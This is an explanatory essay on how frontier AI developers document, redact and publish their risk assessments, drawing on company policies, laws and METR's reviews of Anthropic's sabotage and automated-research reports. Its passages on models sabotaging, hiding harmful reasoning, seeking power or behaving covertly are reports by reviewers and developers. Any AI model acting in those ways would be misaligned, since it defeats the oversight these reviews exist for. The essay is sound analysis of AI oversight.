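# Should AI Risk Assessments Publish Their Full Deliberation Record or Only Their Conclusions?

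## What a deliberation record contains, and what AI developers now publish and keep

An AI risk assessment is a judgement about whether an AI model could cause severe harm, and whether the safeguards around it are good enough for its developer to keep training or release it. Such harms include a biological weapon, a crippling cyberattack or an AI system that acts against the people who run it. The companies that build the models do most of the assessments. Staff test the model, write up the results and argue about them, and senior executives decide whether to proceed. Outside specialists sometimes take part, and governments have begun to ask for copies of the assessments.

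Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first company to publish a policy for such assessments, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to be transparent with the public about how they assess risk, but could withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). They were to give more detail to "trusted actors", including their home governments. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, counted twelve companies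 with published policies by August 2025.

An assessment's deliberation record is everything that shows how it reached its conclusion: the test results, the reasoning, the drafts, the objections and replies, and the decision itself. A company that publishes only its conclusions releases the verdict, perhaps with a short summary of reasons, and withholds the rest. Actual practice falls between publishing the full record and publishing only conclusions, and it varies across parts of the record.

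### Four layers of the record

The bottom layer is evidence. Much of it comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes such a test for biological weapons. Testers use a variant of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what it can do. They question it on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release. OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest dangerous ability, and it can then order slower work, such as laboratory studies or questioning by human experts. The evidence layer holds the questions, the model's answers, the scores and the test settings. The settings matter because OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what others could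 get the model to do.

The layer of argument connects test scores to a possible harm, and without that connection the scores mean little. It contains the threat models (accounts of who might cause the harm, and how), the assumptions and the inferences. This argument can be elaborate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight numbered claims in its chapter on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another, that severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind is very unlikely, rests on four claims of its own. The chapter also claims that the threat modelling is sufficient. Readers could not reconstruct this argument from the test scores alone, and they could not check it without evidence such as those scores.

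A separate layer of the record covers disagreement, including internal reviews, objections and the answers to them, dissenting opinions, and changed votes. The last layer covers the decision, including who made it, on what conditions, and which options they rejected.

### Example: an invented assessment

A company has finished a model and wants to know whether it would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Forty volunteers without laboratory training take part in a planning exercise, twenty with the model and twenty with only a search engine. Nine of those with the model produce a workable plan, compared with six of those without it.

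The lead assessor, Ruiz, rates the risk as low, writing that the gap is small and that the hard part of the work is manual skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. Adeyemi, a virologist on the five-person review panel, objects in a memo that the volunteers had only two hours and that the gap was still widening when time ran out. The panel votes three to two in favour of release. Engineers then add a filter that blocks most questions about virology. Chen, who had voted with Adeyemi, now supports release, but Adeyemi still opposes it. The head of safety approves the release with the filter and rejects Adeyemi's proposal to repeat the trial over two weeks.

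If a developer publishes only its conclusions, the public reads that the model poses a low risk of biological misuse with its safeguards in place. That is an honest report of what the majority thought.

If the company also publishes the evidence, readers can calculate that the gap between the groups is 15 percentage points, with a standard error (how far chance alone would typically move such a figure) of about 15 points. The trial is therefore as consistent with no effect as with a model that doubles an amateur's chances. The verdict of "low risk" must then rest on something other than the trial, and readers who have the argument can see that it rests on the assumption about manual skill, which a laboratory scientist might well dispute.

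The two-hour limit would probably appear in the description of the method, but a careful reader of the evidence and the argument could still miss the reason to worry about it, which appears only in the objection in Adeyemi's memo. The record of the decision shows that the company had a way to settle the point and chose not to use it.

### Four choices that the question runs together

Whether to "publish the record" is several decisions at once, and the company in the example could take each of them separately.

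The company must first decide whether to archive the record. If it deletes Adeyemi's memo after the launch, it cannot later choose to disclose it, and anyone investigating an accident will find Ruiz's report but nothing that contradicts it. Archiving the record does not give outsiders access to it, although a court or a regulator may later demand it.

A deliberation record may be open to the public or only to certain readers, such as the company's staff, its board, an external reviewer or a government agency. For biological tests, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, distinguishes information for the public, information for trusted networks of experts, and information that stays private. The company could put its trial results in the public tier and the volunteers' plans in the private one.

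The earlier someone reads the memo, the more they can do with it. An external reviewer who sees it before the head of safety decides may get the two-week trial approved. If the same reviewer sees it a month after launch, they can at best get a correction or a withdrawal, and a historian who sees it in ten years can only help the next panel.

The remaining choice is whether to attribute each recorded view to the person who held it. "One of five reviewers dissented because of the two-hour limit" gives the full technical objection without a name. Naming Adeyemi lets readers weigh the objector's expertise and past record, but colleagues may blame Adeyemi if the objection proves unfounded. Naming Chen could lead to questions about the change of vote.

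The company can combine these choices freely. For example, it could keep the whole record, give a regulator the full file with names on the day of launch, publish the objections without names at the same time, and release the names years later. People who argue for or against "transparency" in general usually have only one of these choices in mind.

### What Anthropic publishes and what it keeps

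Developers spread their assessments over several kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its capabilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards. A risk report is a developer's published account of its models' risks, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic's reports each cover many models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases, but in AI they remain closer to a goal. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it is still building towards them and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

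Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the most detailed company rules on what to release. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company offers publicly, and any models used internally that pose notably greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described.

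The required contents are mostly evidence and argument. Anthropic must state which threats it considers and how it chose them, present test results for each model, and describe its safeguards and how well they work. It must then estimate the remaining risk for each threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The requirements also cover some of the decision layer. The company must discuss whether decisions it made between reports to use a new model internally still appear reasonable. If it defends going ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks anyway, it must set out that comparison too.

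Anthropic's specialists draft the report and then ask colleagues to comment, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, receive the report with the comments and make the decision together. They then send the report, the comments and their decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body that also approves the choice of external reviewers. The public receives the report without the comments, so even if a colleague's objection improved the text, readers cannot tell that anyone objected. The policy does not specify how long Anthropic must keep the comments or whether they carry names.

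Even the report itself exists in more than one version. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and other staff with ordinary clearance a lightly cut one. Before July all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the full text; Anthropic explains the change by the company's growth and by the sensitivity of some material. For the public version, the policy lists four grounds for redaction, the removal of a passage that remains in the full document:

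- legal obligations, such as export controls, national security restrictions or contracts with third parties
- intellectual property, including training methods and trade secrets
- public safety, where someone could use the information to cause harm
- the privacy of individuals.

The list is open-ended, so other grounds are possible. Since July, however, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason, though the policy warns that many of the reasons will be very general. Disclosure shows readers where the argument is incomplete, when they would otherwise believe they had all of it, and gives an external reviewer specific redactions to assess.

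### When an outside review becomes compulsory

External review, a critique by an outside body that may see material the public does not, is the only formal way disagreement about a risk report reaches the public. Anthropic promises to work towards such reviews in general, but it requires one only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the cuts to the public version are so significant that someone with only that version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions. A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The Trust can also demand a public or private review at any time.

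The reviewer receives the report with only the cuts needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. It must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on the goodwill of AI companies to survive. It comments on the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements, and the redactions, including whether the hidden material matters to the disagreements. Anthropic does not restrict what the reviewer may publish, except for confidential details. The weak point is timing, because the reviewer gets the report within a week of its going to the board and the Trust and then has about 30 days, by which time the executives have normally made their decision. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews before the board's own examination, and may require this later.

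Both conditions depend on Anthropic's own judgement, and recent events show how much discretion this gives the company. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording of its stock market filings through the autumn. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Yet according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Both statements can be true, but the rule on compulsory review refers to a model that has crossed the threshold, and the filing does not identify one. Elsewhere, the policy lists outside review of risk reports among the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold, without mentioning redactions. A review of the next report therefore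 seems likely, whichever passage the company relies on.

In practice, reviews began before the rule required them. METR lists five since October 2025, on Anthropic's reports about sabotage, misalignment and automated research, all from before or around the time Anthropic declared the threshold met. Reviews that a company invites are welcome, but the company can also stop inviting them. GovAI's analysts value the risk reports for the added transparency but note that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

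### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI prepares two internal documents, a Capabilities Report that collects the test results and a Safeguards Report that describes the protections and the remaining risk. Both go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The company's leadership then decides. In its framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the panel receives, along with the panel's decision and reasoning. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary, within limits for highly sensitive information. Anthropic's policy has no close equivalent to this explicit promise to keep a record of deliberation.

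The public gets less. For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each category of risk, its reasoning for the release and any other decisive context. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* repeats the promise to publish findings with each frontier model. The company may cut or summarise the material to protect, for example, safety or intellectual property. The framework's passage on public disclosure doesn't require OpenAI to mark the cuts or to publish the opinions of independent experts, which go to the panel as part of the evidence. If the invented company followed these rules, Adeyemi's objection might well remain in the panel's file, and the public might learn nothing about it.

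Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting the framework after a model came close to its critical threshold for cyberattacks (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework puts more emphasis on informing governments. The company aims to inform the authorities when a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards do not yet cover. It reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached such a level, but the framework does not commit the company to publishing it. But Google has published more than the framework requires. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it also published a separate report on the results of its tests under the framework.

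### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and states the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the character of the redactions and justify them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

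That last rule requires a company to archive only what it removes from a document it publishes. It does not cover a memo like Adeyemi's, which was never part of such a document.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to keep records of their tests and results for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterward, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

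Under the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers give most of the record to a regulator. Developers of the most capable models can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report contains their reasons for going ahead and random samples of test inputs and outputs, and they can withhold parts of it only on the basis of national security law. They need to publish only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They must keep their documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. European officials can read far more of the evidence than the Californian public can, but the European public may see less than Californians do.

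Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, calls for a federal duty to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators, on top of the frameworks and system cards that California and New York already require. The full proposal (Anthropic, 2026) would also make developers answer to an agency with the authority to act on the results. None of the provisions described here, whether enacted or proposed, requires a company to publish its internal dissent.

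### Evaluators inside the companies

Most recently, outsiders have gained access to the record on the premises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports that the company has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access resembles that of employees. He also reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 advocated similar steps for the rest of the industry. The essay proposes that the law should require such evaluators.

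On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its own first group of embedded evaluators. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover discussions with employees, how disputes are settled, and disclosure periods before publication. In September, OpenAI had already listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for outside assessors, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

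Unlike readers of a finished report, embedded evaluators can ask staff who objected and why. But what the public learns still depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish, and when. Delaying publication to allow repairs is reasonable when a finding describes a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify when the finding is that the company's reasoning was poor.

### The case for each side

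Supporters of fuller publication point out that developers know far more about their systems than anyone else does. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that reporting safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society would make new risks easier to see and help developers manage risk better. In *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025), METR sets out its views on which information outsiders need to see those risks. Supporters also argue that nobody can check a conclusion published without its evidence. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* calls for companies to release concrete results, forecasts and findings from adversarial testing. It cites an independent analyst who studied the biological tests OpenAI had published for its model o1-preview. The analyst could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's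 own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. This criticism was possible only because OpenAI had published the tests. Amodei adds that detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight of the industry, and that responsible practices spread when competitors can see them.

Those who prefer to publish only conclusions argue that the rest of the record could reveal sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum takes a precautionary approach to biological tests, under which information is shared more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe. Publication could also reveal commercial secrets. In a passage that Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it redacted its August report to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a safety reason as well as a commercial one for anyone who thinks the race between developers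 is dangerous. Reviewers who expect outsiders to read their words may also write less, or less frankly, and raise their real doubts in conversation instead. If this chilling effect is strong, publishing disagreements would mean that fewer are recorded.

These objections apply to different parts of the record. Dangerous details are mainly in the evidence, in test questions and the model's answers, where no reviewer's reputation is at stake. The concern that publication would make reviewers less candid applies mainly to the memos and votes, which often contain nothing a weapon-maker could use. A company with good reason to withhold its transcripts still needs a separate reason to withhold an objection like Adeyemi's, and removing the name might address much of the concern about candour.

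## Evidence from AI risk reports published with their reviews

Several of Anthropic's risk reports were published with, or shortly before, critiques by people who saw more than the public did. Readers can compare the company's conclusion with the objections to it and see what they would have missed from the conclusion alone. METR wrote most of these critiques, and in 2026 it also tried a different arrangement with four companies at once.

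### The 2025 pilot and its two critiques

On 28 October 2025, Anthropic released a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report was about 60 pages long and mainly covered Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when drafting began. It described nine routes to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or distorting decisions inside a government, and argued that the risk from each was low. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the overall risk was very low but not completely negligible. It gave no numerical probability because the team did not think it understood the routes well enough to agree on one.

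Bowman, Wagner and colleagues released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) with two reviews. They presented it as practice for reports that Anthropic's policy would later require. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which had all the information that the report's authors had. The team checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. Bowman recalled in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the team disagreed with some of the report's framing but agreed with its conclusion.

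METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR, an outside reviewer, examined the report. METR received the full text in August and could question staff through a shared chat channel. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its verdict would depend, for example that no training had quietly lowered the model's scores on dangerous capabilities. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether they believed something different. By publication it had managed only one interview, in which it found no substantial inconsistency. METR also asked whether anyone had used the company's whistleblowing channels to complain about the report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage.

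Claude models can write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic uses that text as evidence about their intentions. The evidence is weaker if training has discouraged the models from being open in their reasoning. In a checklist answer, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report, and in the published version it acknowledges that training probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information.

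According to Bowman and colleagues, the work with the two review teams also supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models. Those changes are the most concrete benefit of the exercise, and they came from reviewers' access during drafting. Publication let outsiders learn about the correction, but a reviewer with private access asked the question that prompted it. METR still cannot publish the company's answers to the checklist.

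An earlier version of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections, while the published version contains 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR calls an objection significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's conclusion. Some of the 12 published objections were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were removed before publication. METR gives the totals but does not list the removed objections.

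Bowman and colleagues wrote in a note that the core team did not endorse every concern in the two reviews, and that more discussion and time could have settled some of the disagreements. They published without waiting for consensus. They did not identify the rejected concerns in the note, so readers who want to know how a particular dispute ended have to compare the documents.

Ziegler and Hubinger publicly criticized their colleagues' work under their own names, so attribution does not always prevent such criticism. But this was an easy case, because both reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion and Anthropic did not need the report to justify keeping Opus 4 on the market. The pilot does not show whether an employee would publicly sign a finding that a model was too dangerous to release.

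### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic prepared a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. The model did so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous research that the tests were no longer very useful for measuring its limits. To judge whether the model could automate AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. The company reported that none of the 16 participants believed that improving the software tools around the model could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

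The system card for the same model reported that three of the sixteen had at first answered that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted these five, and its final count included none of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, objected that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result.

Anyone who read only that figure would have thought the participants were unanimous, but almost a third of them had first given an answer that implied a much more capable model. The final count may still be right. Anthropic explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. People do misread survey questions, and asking them what they meant is a sensible way to check.

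But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk, so the follow-up could reduce the number of worried respondents but hardly increase it. If two of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have asked them about it.

METR was also concerned that the follow-up put pressure on respondents, because someone who ticks an alarming box on a form may find it harder to defend that answer to a colleague who gets in touch about it. In March METR was very uncertain how much this had mattered, because it had no detailed description of the follow-up. Such pressure resembles the conformity effect, in which observed experts move towards the group's view to protect their reputation, except that here the observers were colleagues and not the public. If respondents did feel this pressure, the right remedy was to publish their first answers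 as well as their final ones, which Anthropic had done in the system card but not in the report that drew the conclusion.

The section on automated research in Anthropic's wider risk report of February 2026 relied on the same survey, and Anthropic wrote there that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned more about the survey while preparing its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, because Anthropic supplied the questions and summaries of the follow-ups, which had taken place by direct message.

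One of the five had never directly answered no. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and treated the missing answer as a no. METR judged the word "none" inaccurate. An accurate summary would have reported fifteen answers below 50% and one person who did not directly answer. METR is a specialist reviewer and had the unredacted report, but in its own March review it repeated that all five had changed their answers to no. It discovered the mistake only through later correspondence.

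A bigger weakness was that the lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen participants had put the chance at 40%, each would have ticked that box and Anthropic could have reported 0 of 16, even though a 40% chance hardly rules out the capability. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

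The sample was also small. Even if the sixteen had been randomly selected from the company's researchers, a result of zero would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about one researcher in six holding the opposite view. METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The survey began with a statement that it was one of the main inputs to a decision about the model's safety level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was less critical of the follow-ups than it had been in March. It found no reason in the summaries to think that anyone had come under strong pressure, though it had not seen the messages.

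METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low, but it considered the report's evidence inadequate to establish that. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the original report. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research since its release.

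Such reassurance is available only after a model has been on sale for some time. A reader who saw only Anthropic's conclusion would have been right about Opus 4.6, but would have had no reason to doubt the same kind of survey when the company used it to clear a stronger model before launch.

### Five redactions and four tests

Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and marked each gap with a footnote. Anthropic gave misuse and commercial sensitivity as its general grounds. METR could read the missing text, and assessed the cuts by the four tests it had used for the pilot:

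- scope, meaning what kind of material the company removed and how much of it
- justification, meaning whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public
- balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- materiality, meaning whether the missing text affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Four of the cuts were labelled "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The fifth was labelled "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought that disclosing any of the five would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that the company could have released some information from one passage with fairly little harm to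 itself. The hidden text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

In the pilot, the same exercise had changed what the public could read. Anthropic had redacted its grounds for ruling out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Opus 4. METR needed this information to justify its own view of the model, and recommended a public summary. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4 and some details about how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR accepted the remaining redactions on these points, and described them as the only ones material to its assessment.

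This is fairly good evidence that a company can publish a long argument about risk with only small cuts, and that a reviewer who has read the full text can tell everyone else whether the cuts matter. It counts against the view that companies can publish only their conclusions because some details are sensitive.

The four tests, however, apply only to text that Anthropic wrote into a report and then took out. A company does not have to mark the absence of material it never put in a report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the many other things it had explained privately. The section on automated research contained no redactions for METR to comment on, yet METR noted that it relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a survey that the public could not see. Anthropic published the Stress-Testing Team's critique with the pilot in 2025, but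 METR listed the team's draft critique of the Opus 4.6 report among the nonpublic evidence it received.

### Objections that disappeared before publication

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its Opus 4.6 review on 25 February, two weeks after receiving the report. Anthropic revised the report and returned it on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant objections, six minor ones and a ninth that private answers had already settled. This time it published both versions of its review and listed everything it had removed. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the earlier version because it assesses the report Anthropic originally sent.

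Anthropic's central argument treated dangerous goals as arising mainly from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. One of METR's two significant objections was that such goals could plausibly arise in other stages too. The other was that Anthropic should state more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as claims that a test could prove wrong. Two of the minor objections pointed to sentences whose reasoning Anthropic had not explained and which METR did not find obviously true.

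These lost objections matter little for assessing whether Opus 4.6 is safe, since the corrected argument is the one to judge, but they matter more for deciding how far to trust the company's reports in general. If an outsider finds this many gaps in a fortnight, readers have reason to be more cautious about reports that no outsider has examined, and they could not have learned this from the final text alone.

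Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, but it did not publish all of the answers, and some objections were settled in private. For instance, the company had reported that Opus 4.6 was much more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research. METR wanted more analysis of why, and withdrew the objection after Anthropic told it something about the cause. The public knows that METR found the explanation satisfactory but cannot check it.

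To limit the damage, METR labelled the places where private information had changed its mind and gave details where it could. For example, it originally had a significant objection to Anthropic's account of whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, but reduced this to a minor one after receiving more information. METR disclosed that Anthropic's automated scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had then done a basic check of those by hand.

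Private answers did not always help Anthropic. The company admitted to METR that its experiments with one test of covert behaviour had methodological problems, and that the model would probably score lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the report's other experiments. The admission is useful to anyone reading the whole report, and readers learned about it only because METR was free to disclose it.

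### Control over what reviewers publish

METR was not entirely free to publish what it wanted, because under a nondisclosure agreement Anthropic checked each review first. According to METR, both sides informally understood that the check on the pilot review was meant to protect confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. In March, METR rephrased one minor objection to reveal less about how training had changed between two models. The May review was published without cuts.

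However, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It did not use the right, and METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. A reviewer who expects a veto may soften findings in advance, even if the veto is never used. METR's statement in May that the evidence was inadequate suggests that it did not soften much. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders would have known that something was missing if the company had blocked the result.

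The companies assessed in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to veto it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the AI agents that companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their full written reasoning, and a wide range of nonpublic information about the models' capabilities and how the company monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which nonpublic information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

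METR disclosed the concessions it had made to the companies, including that any of them could leave the project without public notice before approving the release of nonpublic information. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell whether any others started and left. A company with embarrassing results has the strongest reason to leave, so the companies in the published report may look better than the industry as a whole.

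Redaction also worked differently than in Anthropic's own reports, which marked each cut with a footnote. Companies could remove or anonymise any nonpublic information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR called this judgement subjective and acknowledged that a number of interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting what companies wanted to remove.

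In some cases METR left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR presented these omissions as one result of its need for strong working relationships with the companies. They might otherwise seem like ordinary good editing, but that explanation raises the question of whether flattering claims would have had to meet the same standard. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, although a regulator or customer might have found those comparisons the most useful part.

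METR stands by its conclusions and argues that later assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. The episode complicates the argument that confidentiality protects candour. METR had good access to confidential material but still held back in public, partly because it relied on the goodwill of the companies it assessed.

### Disagreement that became public by other routes

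METR and the Stress-Testing Team argued with Anthropic about evidence and reasoning, and then agreed that the risk was low. The press has reported much sharper disagreement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

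The companies had sounded calmer in their own accounts three months earlier. In its August risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Anthropic also said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI sounded more worried than Anthropic, and was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities.

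These accounts need not contradict each other. Both companies acknowledge having models that the public cannot use, and the employees who spoke in November may have been referring to newer models than the August report covered. But Anthropic described withholding Model 2 as normal research practice, whereas Mills's sources said the companies had struggled to make their unreleased models safe enough to release. No public document shows whether they were talking about the same models, or how widely staff share these doubts. Two dozen sources are enough to establish that a serious disagreement exists, but people who talk to journalists are not a random sample of employees. If a company published anonymous counts of its staff's views, including their first answers, readers would have a much better idea of how widespread the disagreement is.

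In reply to Mills, an OpenAI spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed training a recent model to allow more security work. Neither spokesperson, as Mills quotes them, disputes that employees have these doubts.

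At least one insider has expressed concern under their own name. Mills quotes a public post from September by Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, who wrote that "The speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Hubinger also co-wrote the 2025 internal critique, which endorsed the finding of very low risk from Opus 4. The two statements are consistent because the critique concerned an old model and the post concerned the pace of the whole field. Because both carry Hubinger's name, readers can follow how one expert's concerns developed over eleven months, which they could not do with anonymous sources.

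David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in an *Atlantic* essay on 3 October that AI companies were not nearly careful enough, and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He also told NPR that the company's culture "is broken", as Simon reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

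The essay criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports Robinson's argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

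An objection like Robinson's does not fit easily into the report that accompanies a launch, because it concerns how quickly launches follow one another rather than the evidence about any one model. Even the complete files of the 12 assessments might not contain it unless someone raised it in writing at the time. A developer that wanted its record to include such views would have to ask for them, for example by inviting reviewers to comment on the schedule as well as the test results.

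Objecting publicly can harm the person who does it. Bot Mutiny notes that Robinson's departure followed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, although nothing reported so far connects the two events. Employees who doubt a decision and have no official way to publish their reasons can resign or talk to a journalist anonymously. Either way, the objection may reach readers long after the decision, and without the test results they need to judge it.

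## Formal models of observed experts, and a laboratory test

Robinson and the employees who spoke to Mills risked their careers to be heard. Reviewers who keep their jobs face a milder version of that risk whenever they write something that outsiders may read. Economists say such experts have "career concerns", meaning that they care how able other people think they are because their pay, their next job or their pride depends on it. Models of career concerns predict that observed experts will prepare better but may report less honestly.

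### Why observation makes experts work harder

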